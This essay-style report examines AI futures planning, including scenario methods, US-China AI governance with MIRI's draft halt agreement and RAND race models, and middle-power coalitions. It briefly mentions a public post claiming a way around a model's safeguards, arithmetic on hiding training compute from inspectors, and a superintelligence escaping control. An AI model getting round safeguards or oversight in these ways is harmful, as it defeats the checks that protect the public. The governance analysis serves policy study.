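Reading only one detailed scenario, such as *AI 2027*, can bias undecided people towards the future it describes, though it may have less effect on those who are already sure. After the port's experts had worked through just one scenario, 63% of their changed judgements about investments that were useful in it became more favourable, and 69% of those about investments that were wasteful in it became less favourable. Experts who had started out certain were about half as likely as the average to change their minds.

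Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, count 23 distinct approaches to creating scenarios and say researchers have tested few of them. In one forecasting tournament, participants received less than an hour of training a year, either in probability or in developing scenarios. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls this a rare case in which training people to overcome their biases worked. But the scenario course also taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100%, and the tournament rewarded accurate forecasts rather than good preparation. Scenario exercises change which options experts prefer, but nobody has yet shown that this leaves organisations better off.

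### Listing futures by computer

People usually write only a few scenarios at a time. In *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, 2019), 40 trained Turkish students each wrote three to six scenarios of what might follow if Turkey banned Syrian refugees from entering. Polyscene, a program that Abdelwahed and colleagues described in October 2026, instead searches all the sequences of events that its rules allow, up to a fixed length.

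The main test covered China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or at peace, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations. The program starts from the countries' relations on 1 January 2021, which it reads partly from a database of machine-coded news. It then builds sequences of up to five events from 65 kinds of action, such as threats, sanctions and mobilisations. Each action must advance a goal of the country that takes it, respond to another country's action, or lead to something that does. Each must connect to the rest of the story. The program returns one story for every combination of wars it can reach, and does not rank the stories by likelihood.

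The program reached eight combinations, in which five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war. By 1 January 2026, three of those five pairs had fought: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Iran had not fought Ukraine, and Russia had not fought the United States. None of the ten pairs that the program left at peace had fought either. Five pairs picked at random would have included all three wars only about 2% of the time.

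Random picking is a weak baseline, though. Russia had backed a war in eastern Ukraine since 2014, and Abdelwahed and colleagues classify Iran and the United States as at war in January 2020, a year before the program's starting date. An informed person could have written much the same list. The scoring was also generous, because it counted any exchange in which both sides struck the other's forces or territory as a war, including the three-day exchange between Iran and the United States in June 2025. By contrast, the program classified a pair as at war on the starting date only if each side had used force at least 280 times in one week.

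Hindsight may also have shaped the model, because its developers wrote the rules and chose the countries after the wars had happened. A different six countries might have produced more false alarms or missed a war. As precautions, the developers used data from 2020 to set the thresholds for reading the news, and they chose a limit of five events because it is the smallest that allows two wars in one story. The limit doesn't explain the hits, since four events are enough to produce all five of the single wars. But the goals and preconditions in the model are human judgements, and the developers present the comparison with history as an illustration, not as a standalone test. A fair test would be to publish a list for 2027 to 2031 now and later compare it with what happened.

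The program's stories are less convincing than its list of wars. In its account of the war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support against Russia and then threatens Russia, which masses its forces and attacks. In the actual war, Iran supplied Russia with drones. A planner who relied on the program's story would have prepared for a war that did happen, but would have watched for the wrong signposts.

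Polyscene also cannot generate scenarios that depend on something its model leaves out. In a second test, on shipping, it missed the use of railways to carry cargo around the drought-stricken Panama Canal because the model contained no railway. A version for AI in which only states could act would never generate a future in which a company defies a state, however many events it allowed.

### Too many branches, too little attention

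Planners can group neglected futures by the decision they affect instead of by their plot. Otherwise they may never finish, because every branch could have further branches. For the government in the example, it hardly matters whether access ends because of an American export order, a supplier's collapse or a severed cable, if the same fallback works in all three cases. Polyscene similarly treats two stories that end in the same wars as one. Planners can stop searching when new branches no longer change any decision.

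Detail is a harder problem because it makes a story more convincing but less likely. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance of all five happening is only about 33%. Yet people often judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of the events alone, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. Costello and Watts (2017) report in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* that people make this error at least 80% of the time for some events and very rarely for others.

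Schoemaker suggested that scenarios might work through this error. A detailed story would make a neglected future seem likelier, so people would consider a wider range of outcomes. Derbyshire and colleagues doubt this, because neither Phadnis's team nor their own reproduced the 1993 result. In a reply to Schoemaker, also titled *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (2023), they accept that the 1993 study did not test his explanation directly.

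Considering many alternatives can also lead planners to overestimate how likely they all are. CXO Advisory, summarising Philip Tetlock's research on expert judgement, reports that the best experts are open-minded, but that open-minded people risk giving alternatives probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Planners can guard against both errors by estimating how likely a branch is before anyone writes its story, and by making the probabilities of all the branches, plus "none of these", add up to 100%.

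The best reason to ignore most branches is that analysts have limited time. An analyst who spends a month on a future that never arrives certainly loses a month of work on the likely one, while the benefit is speculative. Sarma and colleagues would concentrate on cases that are plausible, consequential and demanding, particularly those that lack adequate preparation. They add that planning for difficult cases often produces tools that also help in easier ones. That is a good reason to prefer preparations that work in several branches, but on its own it could justify almost any exercise. A short first screening limits the time spent, provided that planners are willing to drop most of the branches they screen.

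### Four questions for every branch

1. Which decision changes? The answer has to name a decision-maker and something that person or body would do differently. If nobody can name either, the branch may still be worth understanding, but it has no planning value.

2. What is the first signpost? It should be something that people can observe while there is still time to act. A signpost that appears only after the outcome is settled is useless to a planner, however reliable it is.

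3. What cheap preparation exists? A precaution that costs little if the branch never happens can be worth taking at a probability of 1 or 2%. An expensive one needs much better odds, or a loss so large that nobody could recover from it.

4. What could preparing make worse? Schelling thought the Americans had forgotten before Pearl Harbor that a force meant to deter an attack can also be an excellent target. He believed Japan would have called off the attack if the fleet had not been there. A government that stockpiles chips in case of an export ban could likewise alarm the supplier into imposing one.

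## The United States and China governing AI jointly

In this branch, the United States and China remain the two leading powers in AI but stop racing each other. Joint governance means rules on AI development that both governments accept, apply to themselves and help enforce. No such rules existed in December 2026, but the two governments had set up a regular dialogue on AI and promised to open a channel for serious incidents.

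### Four arrangements that pass for cooperation

Officials and journalists use the word "cooperation" for arrangements with very different effects. Talks and hotlines let governments exchange information but don't limit what either country builds. Under parallel restraint, each country limits its own development because it expects the other to do the same, but neither lets the other inspect anything. In a verified joint regime, both accept the same written limits and each can check that the other complies. In a duopoly, the two impose rules on everyone else, whether or not they follow those rules themselves.

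Talks don't always lead to limits. Washington and Moscow opened a hotline in 1963, but their combined nuclear arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s. The United States and China could also form a duopoly without trusting each other, by refusing to sell advanced chips to anyone else while still racing each other. Only a verified regime fully meets the definition of joint governance. Parallel restraint would require less of both sides, and some strategists would start with something close to it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, for example, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

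### What the two governments wrote down in 2026, and what they only said

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 made the two countries' dialogue on AI more pragmatic, according to a commentary from Fudan University (2026). The two sides discussed AI again during trade consultations in September, as Zhang reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days and produced the year's only detailed written commitments on AI between the two countries.

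*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's own account of the visit. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and reported that both leaders had agreed to use that name, but China's State Council still calls it AI.

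Neither account defines an incident. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, also ruled out anything more ambitious, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

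On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the two sides had not committed to slowing AI development.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Catherine Thorbecke reported both statements in a December column. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent went further and told CNBC that the leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions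 that use AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) describes a narrower promise about major military decisions, and adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

So far, this amounts to talks and a planned hotline. The Shenzhen understanding would become parallel restraint if either military changed its rules because of it, but neither has announced a change. Even then, the promise would cover only how armed forces use AI, not how companies develop it, so both countries could keep it and still race as fast as before.

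### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed design for a verified regime comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley whose staff believe that developers will not solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a halt, which could last for decades, on training AI models much more capable than existing ones. People could keep using the existing models.

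An Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It can later admit other states that have significant power or particular influence over AI development. Scher and colleagues want few parties involved in changing the rules, so the council can react quickly. A technical body coordinates the restrictions and inspections.

The draft's main limit is on training runs, measured in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations a run uses. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Runs below 10²² would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft would ban training another model on that scale.

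A second limit bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. A hidden cluster of 16 running at half that speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for a banned run, but only two weeks to reach 10²², the threshold for a run that needs approval. A run that only needs approval would therefore be easy to hide, and a hundred hidden clusters working together could finish a banned run in two weeks.

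To verify compliance, governments would first locate existing chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, data on electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips and check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Meanwhile, members would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that would reduce the need for inspections. The United States and China could also each check the other independently.

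Better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same compute, so the draft also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would help people evade the checks. Inspectors would enforce this restriction partly by interviewing researchers. Laboratories would probably find the restriction the most intrusive part of the agreement, and compliance with it is harder to verify than the number of chips.

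Members would first offer outside countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They would deny holdouts AI chips and the inputs for making them, and could add sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they would disrupt any project heading for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues consider this pressure essential. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

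They acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI and America's lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist, and offer a version that governments could introduce in stages.

### The race as a game

Whether two rivals could keep such an agreement depends on what each would gain by breaking it. RAND has published two models of that choice. In one, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the American and Chinese economies would grow most if the two countries cooperated, but sabotage is each country's best option whatever the other does, so both choose it. The outlook worsens when Root adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds or the option of striking first. Cooperation to prevent proliferation becomes possible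 only when the model includes risks that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse and misalignment.

An earlier RAND model, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), shows how large the shared risk has to be. In the model, one of two countries will certainly build AGI, and each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

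These rules give the following expected payoffs:

- If both keep to the baseline, each receives 0.5A + 0.5B.
- If both accelerate, each receives 0.5A + 0.5B − c.
- If one accelerates, it receives (1 − x)A + xB − c, and the other receives xA + (1 − x)B − c.

A country whose rival keeps to the baseline therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c by accelerating. The first term, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is the head start. If the head start exceeds c, each country accelerates whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up worse off than if both had held back. If c is larger, holding back together becomes an equilibrium, meaning neither country can gain by changing its choice alone.

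With invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.3 for x, the head start is worth 16. The table gives one country's payoff at two levels of shared risk.

| This country's choice | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, c = 10 | 60 | 34 |
| Accelerated, c = 10 | 66 | 50 |
| Baseline, c = 30 | 60 | 14 |
| Accelerated, c = 30 | 46 | 30 |

When c is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. When c is 30, it is better only if the rival accelerates too. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium, and fear of an accident does not end it unless each government also believes the other will hold back. In this model, a government should hold back only if it thinks the probability that the other will do so is greater than the head start divided by c, which here is 16/30, or about 53%. That threshold falls as both countries' fear of an accident grows, and would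 be about 27% if c were 60.

Inspections give each government better grounds for confidence. They also shrink the head start, because a country that detects cheating early can respond before it falls far behind. If quick detection raised x from 0.3 to 0.45, the head start would be worth only 4, and cooperation would be an equilibrium even with c at 10. Inspections are the best answer to Aschenbrenner's claim that either side could break out of a treaty, but this answer works only if inspectors find cheating within weeks or months.

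Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, and AGI might arrive in any of them. The two countries can then sustain cooperation if each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. The threat works best when AGI is probably far off and when both countries do better in the meantime by holding back than by racing. It has little effect on a government that expects to have AGI next year, yet governments will probably take the danger most seriously when AGI looks close.

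The model simplifies the two countries' choice by assuming that they are equals with the same beliefs and that someone builds AGI in every outcome. It can therefore help assess an agreement to proceed carefully, but it is of little use for assessing MIRI's proposal, under which nobody would build AGI for a long time.

### Whether the conditions hold

A joint regime would require both governments to fear losing control of AI, or its spread to others, more than they want to win. Both motives appear in their leaders' public statements. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Xi calling at the September summit for AI to remain under human control, and Trump telling reporters earlier that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins". It also quotes analysts who think competition makes substantial cooperation unlikely soon. The two governments may find it easier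 to act on their common interest in keeping AI from terrorists, because neither would have to accept that its own systems could escape control. CNAS described the idea of AGI as having less influence in China's AI community. A government that expects less from AGI has less reason to race for it, but also less reason to accept foreign inspectors in order to prevent it.

The belief that one side can win decisively would also prevent a deal. China trails by months, and Aschenbrenner's decisive advantage would take a lead of one to three years. That should make both governments doubt they could win outright. But American officials may expect their lead to grow as AI speeds up AI research, and they would give up more than China in a freeze. The president in *AI 2027* refuses China's offer of a pause for this reason. The best time for an agreement may be when neither country is sure who is ahead,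 or when both have had a bad scare.

Leaders would also have to bind their successors, since the regime would have to outlast several American presidents. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and even then presidents have withdrawn from arms-control treaties, as George W. Bush did in 2002 and Trump did in 2019. Current American policy is far from what MIRI's draft would require. Brookings reports that an executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government early access to certain frontier models and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Xi faces no comparable obstacles at home, so China could more easily make a commitment and more easily abandon it. Physical controls might bind governments better than a treaty alone. If most AI chips were in monitored buildings, a new leader who wanted to restart the race would first have to expel the inspectors, and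 the other country would notice.

The remaining condition is that each country can check the other's compliance. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) asks what could make MIRI's plan unworkable. Most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, so inspectors would know where to start. Smuggled chips are harder to find because they may leave no formal records. Military sites are harder still to inspect, because even a country that had declared every chip would have to let its rival look inside secret facilities to prove it. If the two sides came to distrust the monitoring equipment, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm they are off, but they would then also lose the use of existing AI.

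Checking compliance becomes much harder once someone has trained a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A government also could not easily prove that it had deleted every copy, since the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a harmful successor, even if it is fairly harmless itself. Inspections would therefore have to start before anyone trains the first such model, and nobody knows in advance which model that will be.

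### How the means of restraint erode

*The Closing Window* lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversibility | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods and gains from running models for longer; development of dangerous models; release of dangerous models; release of autonomous models |
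| Difficult | Existing chips that nobody can track; new chip production that nobody can track; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Ways around hardware monitoring; influence of AI companies; refusal of international verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |

All five of the nearly irreversible pathways are technical, while three of the four reversible ones are political. A government that loses the will to negotiate may recover it after an election or an accident, but by then it may have lost the means to enforce an agreement. This is a strong reason to prepare for verification before there is political support for an agreement.

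Algorithmic progress could quickly deprive governments of the means to control AI. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, a hundred times MIRI's limit. Developers could train an equally capable model within the limit after a little over four years at the slowest rate, or after less than 14 months at the fastest. These estimates support urgency, but their range is too wide to establish how long governments have. MIRI's draft also restricts research because a fixed limit on compute would soon permit the models it was meant to prevent.

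Barnett works at MIRI and favours a halt, so he has reason to describe the opportunity for one as brief. His grades are judgements rather than measurements. But the main argument does not depend on MIRI's view of extinction, because governments need much the same ability to monitor chips whether they want to stop AI development, slow it, or require particular safety measures. Governments that accept voluntary reports from companies need much less of this ability.

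### Two governments in charge of everyone else

Outsiders have good reason to fear a successful agreement. The two countries would decide who else could train advanced models, and would enforce their decisions with export controls and, if necessary, sabotage. Countries such as Brazil and Nigeria would be subject to rules they had not helped to write. Either government could also use a worldwide register of chips, or its power to question researchers, against people who have nothing to do with superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian power, although they think an unrestrained race creates more.

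MIRI's draft binds both superpowers, which is fairer than limiting only outsiders, but equal limits can still preserve an unequal starting position. If training stopped tomorrow, the United States and China would keep the strongest existing models and most of the data centres to run them. The UN's consultations on AI suggest how other countries might react. According to Brookings, governments ranked building up their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

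The objection is stronger against a duopoly than against joint regimes in general, but designers cannot avoid it by leaving outsiders unrestricted. Scher and colleagues estimate that this would give a third developer the lead within a few years. Designers could still make the rules easier to accept by giving other states seats on the council from the beginning and having the restrictions expire unless members renewed them. Middle powers might also serve as neutral verifiers, so that the two rivals would not inspect each other and everyone else on their own authority.

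For now, the two governments are mostly building separate camps. Twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement to create China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and 24 have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI. Each superpower could later bring its partners into a duopoly. The separate camps give smaller countries a choice of patron, which a joint regime would reduce.

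### Preparations and signposts

Based on the evidence in 2026, a verified regime looks unlikely within the next few years. Planning for one can still change decisions, because some of what it requires takes years to prepare and a crisis might leave only weeks. Three preparations require few resources compared with what could be lost by being unable to act.

Governments and philanthropic funders could pay for research on verification now. Inspectors need a way to tell training from ordinary use without seeing a company's secrets, and each side must be able to trust equipment in buildings that the other controls. American officials could test such methods in American data centres without China's cooperation. Negotiators would also learn from failed trials which promises not to rely on.

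Recording where advanced chips go is more urgent, because officials would struggle to reconstruct years of missing records later. Requiring sellers and data centres to report this information would cost little while the industry is concentrated. The rule would be worthwhile even if no agreement followed, because it would also help the United States enforce its export controls.

An agreement would also need people who could negotiate it. In 2026 the Treasury secretary led the American side, and some of the talks took place within trade consultations. That arrangement may be enough to set up a hotline, but negotiating inspections would take specialists in chips, model training, arms control and Chinese law, and a government can't train them in the middle of a crisis. Smaller countries could prepare by deciding what they would demand in return for joining before the United States and China settle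 the terms.

Preparation has risks. Barnett warns that governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips or move them to secret sites, which would make the ban harder to enforce. Published research on monitoring could help people evade it. A chip register would be as useful to a duopoly as to a fair agreement, so countries that contribute to a register should ask early who will control it.

The signposts differ for each arrangement:

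| Arrangement | An early signpost |
|---|---|
| Working talks and hotline | Both governments define an incident, name the officials on duty and use the channel for a real one |
| Parallel restraint | One government orders its own developers or armed forces to hold back, and the other follows |
| Verified joint regime | The two exchange chip inventories, or one admits the other's inspectors to a large data centre |
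| Duopoly | The two restrict other countries' access to chips or models without accepting limits at home |

Planners would learn much more from a single inspection of a working data centre than from another summit statement about human control, which either leader can make without giving anything up. Even if the inspectors found nothing, the host would have shown that it was willing to accept a real risk to its secrets.

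## Coalitions of middle powers

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave other countries under rules they had not written. In this branch, some of those countries form a coalition and set their own terms. They need enough leverage to change how Washington, Beijing or the leading companies behave, but they don't need to build the best AI. Their leverage is that they could jointly withhold something valuable, such as a market, money, sites for data centres or help with inspections.

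Most national AI strategies aim for less than full independence. A government that buys access to American models accepts the seller's conditions. One that aligns with a superpower may get better conditions, but the superpower can change them. A national model brings independence only if it can replace the foreign one. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four pathways: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing resources with other states, and hedging between suppliers. Only sharing resources requires a coalition. The paper's example of successful alignment is the United Arab Emirates, which gave up hopes of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI and a large data centre. The UAE bargained alone, but few countries have as much capital and energy to offer.

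### Which countries count

A middle power is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that does not lead frontier AI development. Scholars disagree about which states qualify. Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, suggests the G20 without the United States and China as a shorthand, which includes Russia and leaves out Singapore. Segal counts the Gulf states and India. The list in *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), by the funder Astralis Foundation, includes Singapore and Switzerland but not the Gulf states or India, though the foundation says the list is not fixed.

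*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) drops wealth as a criterion. It defines a middle power as any jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but can influence how others deploy models. The sample therefore includes Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but with less compute than the paper's threshold for a frontier model.

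### Four kinds of coalition

A purchasing pool is the easiest kind of coalition to arrange. Members agree on standard contract terms, buy AI services or computing power together, and turn down suppliers that refuse the terms. They might demand notice before a supplier cuts off service, or access on the same day as American customers. Brookings proposes binding reciprocal procurement, in which members would commit to opening public contracts to one another's suppliers.

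A jointly owned frontier laboratory would pool its members' money, staff and chips to build a model that they control. Under shared market rules, developers would have to meet common requirements, such as safety tests, before selling to the members' citizens. As neutral verifiers, middle powers would check whether the United States and China were keeping an agreement like the one MIRI drafted. A country can join one kind of coalition and refuse another, so Britain could supply inspectors without funding a joint laboratory.

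### The June 2026 access order

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies and institutions a preview of Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company thought a wide release was too risky. On 9 June it released two successors. Fable 5, for the public, had safeguards that blocked some questions about cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5, for selected institutions, lacked some of those safeguards. The next day a well-known figure posted a supposed way around Fable's safeguards on X, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

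On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily check the nationality of everyone using a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, called the order the first export control on specific AI models.

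Anthropic complied but objected. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It said it had seen evidence only of a narrow technique that exposed minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

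The government relented in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners", as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Meanwhile, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. On 30 June Lutnick wrote in a letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that neither Anthropic model still needed an export licence. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

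Allies lost access even though Washington was not targeting them. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that officials were worried about cybersecurity at home and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. Anthropic's executives and American officials negotiated a resolution, and companies and agencies in the United States were the first customers to regain access to Mythos.

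The episode is weaker evidence that Washington would keep allies cut off for long. The order lasted 18 days, covered two models and cut off Americans too. But that gave American customers a reason to want it lifted. If AI companies learn to check users' nationality reliably, a future order could cut off foreigners without affecting American voters.

### Carnegie's four worlds

The harm from a cut-off depends largely on the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. The table shows the four worlds that Winter-Levy and colleagues derive from this premium and the speed of progress. The strategy for *Chokepoint World* is Carnegie's, and the other three are inferences from the worlds' names and the two variables.

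| World | Progress | Frontier premium | Strategy for a middle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chokepoint World* | Fast | Large | Hold a position that makes Washington reluctant to cut it off |
| *Tiered Access* | Slow | Large | Bargain for a high tier and use the time to develop alternatives |
| *Transform or Die* | Fast | Small | Reorganise the economy quickly around models that anyone can get |
| *Adopt for Advantage* | Slow | Small | Compete by using AI better than others do |

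*Chokepoint World* arises if more compute keeps bringing large gains, American companies stop others from training on their models' outputs, and export controls preserve the American lead in chips. Washington then has the motive and the means to ration access. Winter-Levy and colleagues see the June order as the start of such rationing. They advise governments unsure which world to expect to seek leverage in the supply chain, which helps in almost every world, and otherwise to keep their options open. They also warn that the variables are linked, since heavy spending on compute may produce both fast progress and a large gap.

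*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This is good advice as long as they can keep buying frontier AI from other countries.

The premium also differs between tasks and can change within months. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 test by the British and American governments of Kimi K3, then a new Chinese open-weight model. On 41 hacking tasks, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged 20 such break-ins. The Next Web reported that by October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor. A government that had planned around the July gap would have needed to revise its plan by October.

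This creates a problem for purchasing pools. When the premium is large, buyers can less easily walk away and use something cheaper, so they have the least bargaining power when they most need better terms.

### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) examines a future much like *Chokepoint World* and finds that middle powers would have almost no good options. Its argument depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

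The paper begins with the claim that once AI automates AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow until the leader can decisively defeat everyone else militarily. Carnegie treats fast progress with a large gap as only one of four cases, and this difference explains much of the disagreement between the two works. The paper concedes that the future is harder to predict if progress levels off earlier. Even then, it predicts that middle powers will lose diplomatic leverage as foreign companies automate their economies.

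The paper also assumes that no international agreement stops the race. This is a condition of the model, not a finding.

The next premise is that middle powers can neither compete with the superpowers nor deter them. Countries with a critical role in chipmaking could delay a superpower's AI programme, but the paper predicts that the superpowers would build domestic supply chains within "a handful of years". However, the race it describes is so fast that it could be decided in that time. The paper also argues that nuclear threats are too vague and too final to be a reliable deterrent.

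A middle power might then make what the paper calls the Vassal's Wager, which is to ally with one superpower and hope that it wins. For this to work, the patron must build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a war with its rival. It must then choose to respect the ally's sovereignty, even though the ally could do nothing if it didn't. If each condition had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be about 24%.

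A country may still have reason to take the wager despite its low chance of success, because staying out avoids little of the danger. A superintelligence that escaped control would kill people in neutral countries too, and a war between the superpowers would harm most countries. The wager looks worst when compared with a coalition that could reduce these risks for everyone.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes an agreement whose members would restrict AI-related trade with outsiders and punish dangerous research with escalating penalties, up to full economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. All members would escalate together, so that a superpower could not retaliate against just one. The agreement would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of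 its people, so that early signatories would not have to bear the burden alone. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia would easily meet the economic condition, but they have less than a tenth of the world's population, so they would need India or several other populous countries to join. Middle powers have not yet agreed to buy software together, and they are far from ready to threaten the United States with economic isolation.

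### Free riders, defectors and American protection

Countries can benefit from some coalitions without joining them. If European rules lead a developer to make its model safer everywhere, Brazil gets the safer model without contributing anything. A joint laboratory can refuse access to countries that don't help fund it, so free riders are a smaller threat to it than members who leave.

Leicht expects Washington to approach members one at a time. It might offer Britain, for example, large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls. If a project needs all six of its members for four years, and each independently has a 90% chance of staying that long, the group has a 53% chance of holding together. Leicht proposes that members hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, in a form they could not take back if they left.

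Several of the countries that could contribute most to a coalition rely on the United States for their defence. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), Leicht doubts that Japan, South Korea or Britain would reliably join, and expects a core of the EU, Canada and Australia. He says Washington could respond even to this group with tariffs or by withholding intelligence, and that no clever AI policy would solve that problem.

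Chatham House finds that sharing works best among states that face a common threat, trust each other and can enforce discipline. Small groups, such as the Nordic or Gulf states, may coordinate more easily than the EU, but they have less to withhold.

### What a joint laboratory would cost

Leicht puts the price of a joint frontier laboratory at roughly $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
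|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in data centres | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to limit a political backlash | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Teams and technology from existing AI companies | 25 |
| Computing power to use until the data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign coding agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

He warns that his numbers could be off by a lot, and at least one is inconsistent with his other figures. He budgets $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers, but at his stated pay of $5–8 million a year they would cost at most $4.8 billion. The difference is only about 1% of the total.

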